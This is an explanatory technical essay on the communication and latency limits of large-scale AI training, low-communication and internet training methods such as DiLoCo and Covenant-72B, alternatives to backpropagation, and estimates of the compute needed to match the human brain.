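Each training step takes some minimum time, however many chips there are, because the layers have to run in order, forward and then backward, and the next step can't begin until the weights have been updated. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication, with the communication it requires, takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of that is the time a GPU needs for even a tiny multiplication, which they measured at 4.5 microseconds on an A100. The rest is network delay.

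A model with 100 layers has 200 multiplications in each direction, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The worked example has 125,000 steps, so the whole run would take at least 7.5 minutes. Current runs are far from this limit. A typical multiplication in Falcon-180B's training would have taken an A100 about a millisecond, over 200 times the minimum.

Larger models get closer to the floor because they need more tokens and so more steps. If a model has N weights and L layers, trains on 20N tokens and uses batches of B tokens, it needs 20N/B steps. To finish within a time t, with a minimum of τ per multiplication, it must satisfy

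N ≤ tB ÷ (80Lτ).

A model with 100 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens, can have at most about 430 trillion weights. Training one that large would take about 2×10^31 operations.

Latency is a harder limit to escape than bandwidth, because extra chips don't speed up training once it reaches the latency floor. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, ten times as many chips still bring ten times as many links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization might then fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, in which case the larger cluster would still train about 4.6 times as fast.

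### At what scale does moving data cut utilization?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of GPUs. They asked how large a three-month run could be before utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s training a dense model (one without separate experts), their best estimate was 2×10^28 operations.

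They assumed the H100s were in groups of eight, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. They also assumed Chinchilla scaling, a critical batch size that grows as the sixth root of training compute, and a number of layers that grows as the number of weights to the power 0.27. They found little published research on how deep a model should be, so they inferred the 0.27 from whatever models had been trained for an earlier study. Their simulation did not include chip failures.

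The H100's limit was slightly lower than the older A100's limit of 3×10^28. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but its links and memory have not improved as much. Better networks would help most if both bandwidth and latency improved.

| Simulated hardware, dense model | Operations at which utilization starts to fall |
|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2×10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 |
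| Fast links between all GPUs | 4×10^29 |
| Both | 5×10^31 |

The batch-size assumption matters even more. Zhang and colleagues reported steeper growth in critical batch size in a paper that came out just before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's. When Epoch AI put that growth into the same model, utilization started to fall at about 3×10^30 instead of 2×10^28. DeepSeek researchers reported still steeper growth, which moves the point to 3×10^33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. With the same hardware, the estimate therefore ranges over five orders of magnitude, depending on how quickly the critical batch size grows.

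Recent models have been trained with much larger batches than the 4 million tokens assumed in the simple latency formula. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The latency limit on training compute grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch this large would raise the limit for a dense model about 250-fold. Using experts lowers the limit by a factor of about 18 for a model that uses as small a share of its weights as DeepSeek-V3 does. Together, the two changes raise the limit about 14-fold, so the original estimate now looks pessimistic.

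Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5×10^26 operations. The lower estimate of the limit, 2×10^28, is 40 times larger. Training runs would grow that much in about two and a half years at the rate Epoch AI has reported, four to five times a year, so this limit would matter soon if the estimate were right. The higher estimate, 3×10^30, is less likely to be the first limit reached, because even 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

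### Training at several sites

Developers may also have to spread a training run over several sites because no single site has enough electricity. Epoch AI worked out whether 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, could do a run of 5×10^28 operations. The model would have 72 trillion weights, with 4 trillion active for each token, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

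Epoch AI extrapolated from published work to estimate a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Adding the time to send the gradients over links of 6 million gigabits a second, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during each exchange, this would add less than 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

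Distance alone is therefore not a major obstacle for an organization that can lay its own fibre. But the analysis assumes that each data centre can coordinate its own chips, which is the problem Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied. It also relies on a batch about 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Smaller batches would shorten each step, so the sites would have to exchange gradients more often.

An ordinary business internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the gradients of a model with at most 560 million weights in under a second. Training large models over such connections requires the sites to communicate much less.

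### Synchronizing less often

Researchers at Google developed a method called DiLoCo (for distributed low-communication training), in which separate groups of chips, called learners, work alone for many steps between exchanges. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

1. Every learner starts with the same weights and takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text.
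2. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
3. The system averages these differences and treats the result as if it were a gradient. It updates the shared weights with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.
4. All the learners copy the shared weights and start again.

The learners exchange data only once every H steps, and each exchange involves about as much data as one ordinary step would. Simply averaging the learners' weights, without momentum, gives a much worse model.

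A small experiment shows how H affects quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) trained a language model on two and on four machines and measured its perplexity (lower means better predictions).

| Method | Perplexity, two machines | Perplexity, four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 34.13 | 34.12 |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.35 | 33.33 |
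| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.37 | 35.99 |

Waiting 512 steps made the model worse in both cases. Waiting 128 steps made it worse in one case and better in the other, so the experiment doesn't establish whether that interval does any harm.

The original DiLoCo sends all its data in one burst, so it still briefly needs a fast link. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, while the learners keep training. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets learners train without waiting for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result.

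In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized them in turn, one per step. They report that in simulation this needs 0.84 gigabits a second between eight data centres, while ordinary data parallelism needs 198, more than 200 times as much. They also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

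Quality barely changed in these tests. A model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with eight learners and 70.1% with ordinary training. On image benchmarks, the averages were 58.8% and 58.7%. Results were similar for models with up to 9 billion weights trained on less text. Frontier models are far larger, so it is unclear whether this holds at the scale where developers would most need it.

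Having learners work separately also limits the damage from chip failures, a factor Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, a cluster of this size did useful work 58% of the time with ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips, and 88% of the time with eight separate learners. At this scale, keeping every chip synchronized can waste more time than exchanging data.

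DiLoCo helps less with the bottleneck inside a data centre. If the 1,000 replicas in the worked example were grouped into eight learners, the 125 replicas in each learner would still exchange gradients at every step, and each chip would still receive 4 GB. Making every replica a separate learner would solve this, but Douillard and colleagues tested no more than 16 learners. The latency floor would also remain, because each learner still runs every layer in order at every step.

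### Training over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these internet runs with a published amount of training text. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that volunteers could connect or withdraw at any time. Each participant took 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only a compressed summary of how its weights had changed.

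Each participant compresses its update in blocks of 4,096 numbers. It sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send the whole block as four-byte numbers. The participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later rounds, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. Because participants exchange updates only once every 30 steps, each uploads about 4,400 times less than it would by sending four-byte gradients at every step. Each participant uploads about 2 GB per round but has to download the compressed updates of all the others whose work the system accepts, so its downloads grow with the number of accepted participants.

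On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of communicating less. An earlier account of the run, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), gives an MMLU score of 61.1% after about a trillion tokens. Some of the later gain probably came from the higher-quality text that Lidin and colleagues used at the end of training.

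*Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, instead used pipeline parallelism over the internet, so a participant needed to hold only some of the layers. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. For each unit of computing power, they processed 63% as many tokens as H100s in a data centre.

The table compares training runs over the internet, with arithmetic estimated at six operations per weight per token. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from Lidin and colleagues.

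| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Main way of reducing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | DiLoCo with one-byte numbers |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Smaller exchange at every step |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | Pipeline groups with compressed messages |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Compressed exchange every 30 steps |

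Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much arithmetic as training Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a similar gap for earlier training runs over the internet.

Other groups report models with more weights. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, and Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* announces a distributed training run for a model with 100 billion weights. The number of weights alone is a poor measure of progress in these methods, because even a very large model may have been trained only briefly.

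Memory limits who can take part in training. In DiLoCo and closely related methods, every participant has to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos AI points out that each participant in Covenant-72B therefore needed at least eight B200 GPUs, at about $50 an hour. Splitting the model between participants removes that requirement, but they then have to exchange data for every token.

### What reinforcement learning changes

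Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, so the system has to generate them by decoding before it can train on them.

Generating the text can take as much chip time as learning from it. At 40% utilization, an example chip can train the model with 100 billion weights on about 2,700 tokens a second. It can generate slightly fewer tokens a second with contexts of 10,000 tokens, but only about an eleventh as many with contexts of 100,000. With long contexts, generation therefore takes most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits much of the run even though learning does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory.

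The links between chips matter less when training involves generating many attempts, because separate copies of the model can work on different attempts without exchanging data. Epoch AI notes that this work is easier to spread over many chips than ordinary training. A chip that generates attempts needs new weights only after each update. Receiving 100 GB of weights at 50 GB a second takes 2 seconds, while writing a 10,000-token attempt at 40 tokens a second takes more than four minutes.

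Those four minutes are a new kind of minimum delay. If the system waits for every attempt to finish before it changes the weights, 1,000 updates take at least 2.9 days. With attempts of 100,000 tokens they take about 28 days, and adding more copies doesn't shorten that. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but some of the text then comes from out-of-date weights. They can also spread each copy over many chips, which speeds up each attempt but greatly reduces the total text the chips produce.

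## Does learning need information from far away?

Training a neural network requires working out how much each weight contributed to an error that appears only at the network's output, then changing the weight accordingly. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Brains face it too. When someone misses a catch, some of the synapses responsible may be many neurons away from the muscles, and nothing at those synapses directly registers the miss.

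### How backpropagation sends the error back

Developers train nearly all large networks with backpropagation, which finds the gradient for every weight by passing the error back through the network. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units (A and B) and one output. Each hidden unit passes on any positive total input unchanged. With an input of 2 and the weights in the table, A's activity is 1 and B's is 3. The output is 2×1 − 1×3 = −1. If the target is 1, the error (output minus target) is −2.

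| Weight | Value | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | error × A's output weight × input = −2 × 2 × 2 = −8 | 0.58 |
| Input to B | 1.5 | error × B's output weight × input = −2 × −1 × 2 = 4 | 1.46 |
| A to output | 2 | error × A's activity = −2 × 1 = −2 | 2.02 |
| B to output | −1 | error × B's activity = −2 × 3 = −6 | −0.94 |

Each weight moves against its gradient, here by a hundredth of it. The output then rises from −1 to about −0.4.

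The two input weights have to move in opposite directions, even though they carry the same input, lead to active units and share the same error. The reason lies further along the network, where A's output weight is positive and B's is negative. For a hidden unit j in a network with several outputs, the gradient of the weight from input i is

x_i × s_j × Σ_k v_kj e_k,

where x_i is the input, s_j is how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its total input, v_kj is the weight from the unit to output k, and e_k is the error at that output. The first two quantities are available at the connection. The sum has to come from the next layer, which in a deeper network gets its own errors from the layer after it.

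The error message that backpropagation sends to a layer is small compared with the number of weights it changes. A layer with 10,000 units and 10,000 inputs has 100 million weights but receives only 10,000 error values per example, one for each unit. Waiting for the message can be a bigger problem than its size. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer cannot update its weights or free the memory holding its activities until the error has come back through every later layer.

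### Why brains probably learn some other way

A chip can pass errors back through the same weights it used in the forward pass, because it can read them from memory in any order. A synapse transmits spikes in one direction only, so to pass errors back a brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths kept matching the first as both changed. This requirement is known as the weight-transport problem.

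Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, call backpropagation "impossible to implement in a real brain", partly for this reason. They also object that its errors travel back without affecting the activity of the units they pass through, and no known feedback in the brain works this way. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) adds that the forward and backward passes have to happen at separate times. These objections apply to exact backpropagation, and a brain might still approximate it.

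### Learning with less exact feedback

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, sends the error back through fixed random weights. Suppose the feedback weights to A and B in the example are both 1. Both input weights then have a gradient of −2 × 1 × 2 = −4, so both rise by 0.04. This is the wrong direction for B, but the output still improves from −1 to about −0.7, mostly because the output weights learn as before.

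The feedback also becomes more accurate as the network learns. When the output is too low, B's positive feedback weight makes B more active, and B's output weight rises. When the output is too high, B becomes less active and its output weight falls, but by less. Over many examples, this pushes the output weight towards the same sign as the feedback weight.

A variant called direct feedback alignment (DFA) sends the output error straight to every layer, so the layers don't have to wait for each other. This saves time but doesn't necessarily reduce communication, since each layer still needs an error signal for every unit.

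Predictive coding sends the error back as changes in activity. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network tries to minimize

E = ½ × the sum of (activity − predicted activity)² over all units.

In an ordinary forward pass, every prediction is correct and E is zero. To learn, the network moves its output slightly towards the right answer. The output now differs from the prediction, so the layer before it shifts its activity to reduce the difference. That layer's activity then differs from its own prediction, and the errors spread back through the network in this way. Once the activities settle, each weight changes in proportion to the product of its input and the prediction error at the unit it leads to, both of which are available at the connection. In the usual version, though, the size of each shift in activity depends on the forward weights, so the weight-transport problem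 remains.

Equilibrium propagation works in any system that settles into a state of minimum energy, including some physical networks of resistors or springs. The system settles once with only the input, and again with a weak push of strength β towards the right answer. Suppose a connection of strength w contributes −w × h₁ × h₂ to the energy, where h₁ and h₂ are the activities at its two ends. Its strength should then change in proportion to

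(h₁h₂ with the push − h₁h₂ without it) ÷ β.

If the two units' activities are 0.50 and 0.80 at first and 0.52 and 0.81 after a push of strength 0.1, the result is about 0.21, so the connection between them should become stronger. This calculation needs only the activities of those two units, but the connection has to influence both equally, unlike a synapse.

Bartunov and colleagues doubt that brains have time to settle in this way before they act. This objection is weaker for predictive coding, which produces its answer in a single forward pass and needs to settle only when it learns.

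### Learning from a single number

Three-factor rules need much less information from far away. Each synapse keeps a fading record of when the neurons on both sides were active together. A chemical signal then reaches many synapses at once and indicates whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. Each synapse changes by

learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × recent joint activity.

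Every synapse receives the same number, so only trial and error can reveal which of them helped. If A happens to be more active than usual just before a good outcome, its connections become stronger, even if the improvement came from B. Such accidents cancel out only over many trials.

The effect of this noise is easiest to calculate for evolution strategies, a related method that randomly changes all the weights, scores the result and moves the weights towards changes that scored well. For an m by n weight matrix, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance of the gradient estimate as proportional to mn + 1. With a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, it would take about 100 million trials to make the noise as small as the gradient. Learning can start long before then, because even noisy steps make progress on average. Three-factor rules that rely on variation in the units' activity have fewer quantities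 to test, since a layer has far fewer units than weights.

Evolution strategies suit computers connected by slow links. If the machines generate the same random changes from a shared starting number, they need to exchange only scores. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a version called EGGROLL for networks with billions of weights, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* reports tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. Much of the work with large language models adjusts a model after its main training, so that work doesn't show that a few scores could replace backpropagation when training a model from scratch.

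*Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) tested something closer to that, training the main body of a small GPT-style model from a few single-number measurements per step. The model's perplexity was 387, compared with 150 for backpropagation with a similar optimizer and 76 for better-tuned backpropagation. Each step also took 3.2 times as long, though it used about a third less memory. These figures come from single runs.

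### How well do these rules scale?

In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors. Many versions did well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but all did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A brain also has evolved structure and other kinds of plasticity, so a learning rule alone may not have to match backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues answer that the brain presumably has a powerful general learning rule, because people learn complex tasks for which evolution did not prepare them.

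Several methods have since come much closer. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) collects the best published result for each family of rules. One of these rules, Weight Mirror, learns feedback weights that match the forward ones, and it nearly equalled backpropagation on ImageNet in 2019. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the first full ImageNet result for either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation.

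Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) improved on DFA in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. They argue that DFA's fixed feedback can't work well in deep networks, because a unit's effect on the output depends on the current input. Their method gives each part of the network a small helper network, which learns to predict the right answer from that part's activity. The helper then estimates how each unit affects the output.

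| Rule | Network | ImageNet accuracy | With backpropagation | What comes from later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Errors, through learned feedback weights |
| Equilibrium propagation with predictive coding | VGG10 | 66.2% | 67.7% | Changes in activity |
| Nonlinear DFA | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% | Output error, sent directly |
| Nonlinear DFA | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% | Output error, sent directly |
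| DFA | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% | Output error, sent directly |
| DFA | ViT-Tiny | 0.7% | 73.6% | Output error, sent directly |
| Forward-Forward variant | not stated | 26.2% | 76.2% (a ResNet-50) | No error signal |

In the Forward-Forward algorithm, each layer has its own objective and receives no error from later layers. The best Forward-Forward result that Al Mubasher and Awad found is far below backpropagation's, although the comparison is with a standard network from another study.

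The two results closest to backpropagation each answer one of the main biological objections but not another. Weight Mirror doesn't need to copy weights, but it still sends back a separate error signal. Kerjan and colleagues send the error through activity, but their method still uses the forward weights in reverse. It also needs several rounds of settling. They found it worked best with about as many rounds as layers, enough for the disturbance to travel from the output back to the input. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports training networks with up to 128 layers using predictive coding, but only on simple classification tasks.

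The figures for both kinds of DFA come from networks that Lin and colleagues divided into three modules, with ordinary backpropagation inside each. Accuracy was lower with finer divisions. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images in 100 categories, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation, 55.4% with nonlinear DFA and four modules, and 50.5% with nonlinear DFA and single-layer modules.

Al Mubasher and Awad distinguish learning rules that send an error back through the network in some form from strictly local rules, which don't. They found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model. They found demonstrations of rules that combine local activity with a reward only in networks of hundreds of units.

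### Local learning in language models

Two recent experiments with language models show more directly what happens when a network gets less information from far away. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split models into two or four blocks. Each block learned to predict the next token using its own output layers, and no error signal passed between blocks.

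The first block predicted almost as well as the complete model, so the later blocks added little. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", meaning that each block learns to make good predictions itself rather than to produce information that later blocks can use. Training the first block to also predict the token after next gave the best results with four blocks, but training later blocks to do the same made the model worse.

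Yin and colleagues also trained blocks separately but gave them a little information from the end of the network. Each block makes its predictions with a copy of the final layer's weights from the previous step. The copy changes slowly and contains no information about the current example. In a two-block model with 1.3 billion weights, this closed about 40% of the gap to backpropagation on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and about 65% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

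The table shows how much higher perplexity was than with backpropagation. The figures from Moon and colleagues are for their best design. The two studies used different text, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

| Study | Weights | Increase with two blocks | Increase with four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | 125 million | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Moon and colleagues | 400 million | 2.7% | 6.4% |
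| Yin and colleagues | 340 million | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | 2 billion | 3.1% | 6.1% |

With four blocks, the gap shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for local learning. But each block in Yin and colleagues' models has at least six layers and uses backpropagation internally. They didn't try eight blocks because the extra output layers would have increased the smallest model's arithmetic by 89%. They trained every model on only 15 billion tokens, fewer than eight per weight for the largest.

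Local learning would not remove the main communication bottleneck in a large cluster. It halves the traffic between pipeline stages by sending nothing backward, but that traffic was less than 1% of the total in the earlier example with 10,000 chips. Its larger benefit is that blocks don't have to wait. This saves memory, which Yin and colleagues used to train up to 1.44 times as fast as backpropagation with the same pipeline.

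The relevant information can also be far away in time, as when an early word affects a much later prediction. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes preliminary experiments on a brain-inspired language model trained without passing errors back through time. The model could still model language to some extent, but it lost the ability to match concepts between languages when translating.

So far, networks seem to need some information from far away to learn difficult tasks, but it can be approximate, delayed or much simpler than an exact gradient. How brains get such information is still unknown.

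### Learning from other copies

Information from far away can also come from another learner. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital systems have a large advantage over people here, because thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and share what they learn by averaging. He calls computation in a brain "mortal" because what the brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and dies with them. A person can pass on knowledge only by getting someone else to imitate the results, which he describes as slow and painful.

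Geoffrey Hinton says in an interview excerpt (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*) that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits at a time. A spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to notes on one of his lectures (Daniliants, *Hinton*), so a trillion bits would take about ten billion sentences.

An estimate of human behaviour supports the same conclusion. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts a person's information throughput at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a trillion bits would take about 3,200 years. A person working at this rate for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce about 17 billion bits, or 2 GB.

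### What the 10 bits a second leave out

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. A typist who writes 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English text has roughly one bit of information per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the preceding ones, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't count, because neither changes the text.

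The low figure therefore depends partly on what researchers count as the task. Someone crossing rough ground makes many small corrections based on what they see and feel, but these aren't counted if the task is only to choose a path. The estimate describes the rate at which behaviour selects between outcomes, not how much the brain computes or how quickly its synapses change.

Other estimates are somewhat higher. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by his company, puts perception and behaviour at under 50 bits a second across many tasks. Even at 50 bits a second, a trillion bits would take over 600 years. A more serious problem for the comparison is that a student watching a demonstration receives far more than 10 bits a second through the eyes, and nobody knows how much of it the brain retains.

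### Bits sent and knowledge gained

The trillion bits are also a poor measure of what the copies learn. In the earlier training example, 100 copies of a model with 100 billion weights average their gradients after every step. At two bytes per weight, each copy's gradient is 1.6 trillion bits, close to Hinton's figure. But each copy reads only 160,000 tokens in that step. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, 15 bits are enough to specify each one, so the text takes up at most 2.4 million bits.

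A copy calculates its gradient from this text and from weights that the other copies already have. The gradient can't contain more information about the world than the text does, so nearly all of the 1.6 trillion bits are redundant. The copy could have sent the text instead, in a message more than 600,000 times smaller. Developers removed much of this redundancy when they trained Covenant-72B with compressed updates.

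Exchanging gradients saves computation, not communication. If the copies sent each other text instead, each would have to process all 16 million tokens in the batch rather than a hundredth of them. Likewise, if 10,000 students each take a different course, a student who wants to know what all the others learned has to study all 10,000 courses.

A short message can also be very useful to someone who already knows a lot. A doctor who reads that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease may treat hundreds of patients differently because of one sentence. The advantage of sharing weights is greater for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing a face.

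Claremont McKenna College quotes Hinton as saying that efficient sharing lets chatbots "learn thousands of times more than any one person". This is plausible as a claim about how much chatbots read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 9 billion tokens. The example model trains on 2 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 times as many. It is over 3,000 times as many as someone would read in an hour a day over the same period.

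Hinton also suspects that chatbots have a better way of learning than brains do. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he says that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion. The exact error signals that backpropagation computes might be one reason. But the chatbot has also read far more, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from its learning rule and how much from the amount of text.

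### Which copies can share?

Averaging works only if each weight has the same role in every copy, so having the same architecture is not enough. If hidden units A and B in the small network at the start are swapped, along with their weights, the network behaves the same as before. But averaging the original and swapped networks gives input weights of 1 and 1 and output weights of 0.5 and 0.5. For an input of 2, the averaged network outputs 2, although both originals output −1. This problem doesn't arise if the copies start from the same weights and don't drift too far apart.

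Averaging gradients at every step keeps the copies identical and gives the same result as one model processing the whole batch. Letting 10,000 copies finish separate courses before averaging them is much more ambitious, since DiLoCo already produced somewhat worse models when a few learners waited 512 steps between exchanges. Even with an exchange at every step, each additional copy helps less once the batch exceeds its critical size.

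Models with different architectures can't average their weights, so they have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do. They can send more than a person could, such as the probability of every token in the vocabulary instead of just the chosen one. But the receiving model has to process each example itself.

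## How many chips would match the brain?

People who estimate how much hardware is needed to match a human brain have usually counted either operations or messages. Both counts start from the number of synapses and how often neurons fire. Neither includes the memory needed to store the synapses, which can require much more hardware than the arithmetic does on current chips.

### Counting operations

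In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signals closely enough to reproduce what it can do. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where he worked, he starts with

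10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes a second = 10^13–10^15 spikes through synapses a second.

In the simplest model, a spike that reaches a synapse adds a number to the receiving neuron's total, which takes about one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case synapses do something more complicated, so the synapses need 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron should fire takes another 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s, because he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. The upper figure is enough for detailed equations that he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

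He thinks learning would probably fit within this range and other kinds of signalling would add little. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much arithmetic as a neuron, the total would still be less than twice as large. But if modeling a neuron took a deep network like the one Beniaguev and his co-authors used, the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s.

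The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Hans Moravec used the retina, assuming that it detects edges and motion ten times a second for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve. Each detection took about 100 calculations in his robots, which gives 10^9 calculations a second for the retina. But the retina does other things too, such as anticipating motion, and recent neural networks that predict its spikes need 10^13–10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses or something else, so the whole-brain estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

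Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An image classifier that does 10^9 operations per image needs 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. His middle estimate assumes that human-level accuracy would take 100 times as much computation and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain. That gives 10^15–10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up".

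The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts are enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures a second. A conventional computer erases at least one bit per FLOP, so it could do no more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s on that power. The brain may not compute with anything like FLOPs, so this is not a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

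The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by the example chip's peak speed. The last two rows use the communication method, discussed below.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Example chips, for arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13–10^17 | 0.0025–25 |
| Functional, retina (Moravec) | 10^12–10^15 | 0.00025–0.25 |
| Functional, retina (neural networks) | 10^16–10^20 | 2.5–25,000 |
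| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13–3×10^17 | 0.0025–75 |
| Limit | at most 10^19–7×10^21 | 2,500–1.75 million |
| Communication, compared with a GPU | 10^14 or less | 0.025 or less |
| Communication, converted from TEPS | 10^16–3×10^17 | 2.5–75 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The first figure is a quarter of the example chip's peak speed.

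These estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith notes that this is often untrue in brain modeling. Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network but could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths it required, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Counting messages

The TEPS benchmark builds a large random graph, which is a network of nodes joined by links called edges. The computer starts at one node, visits all its neighbours, then visits all of theirs, and continues until it has covered the network. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. A brain can't take this test, but AI Impacts treats each spike that arrives at a synapse as one edge followed:

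1.8–3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes a second = 0.18–6.4×10^14 TEPS.

The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, 2.3×10^13 TEPS. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia, and estimated when such hardware would be affordable.

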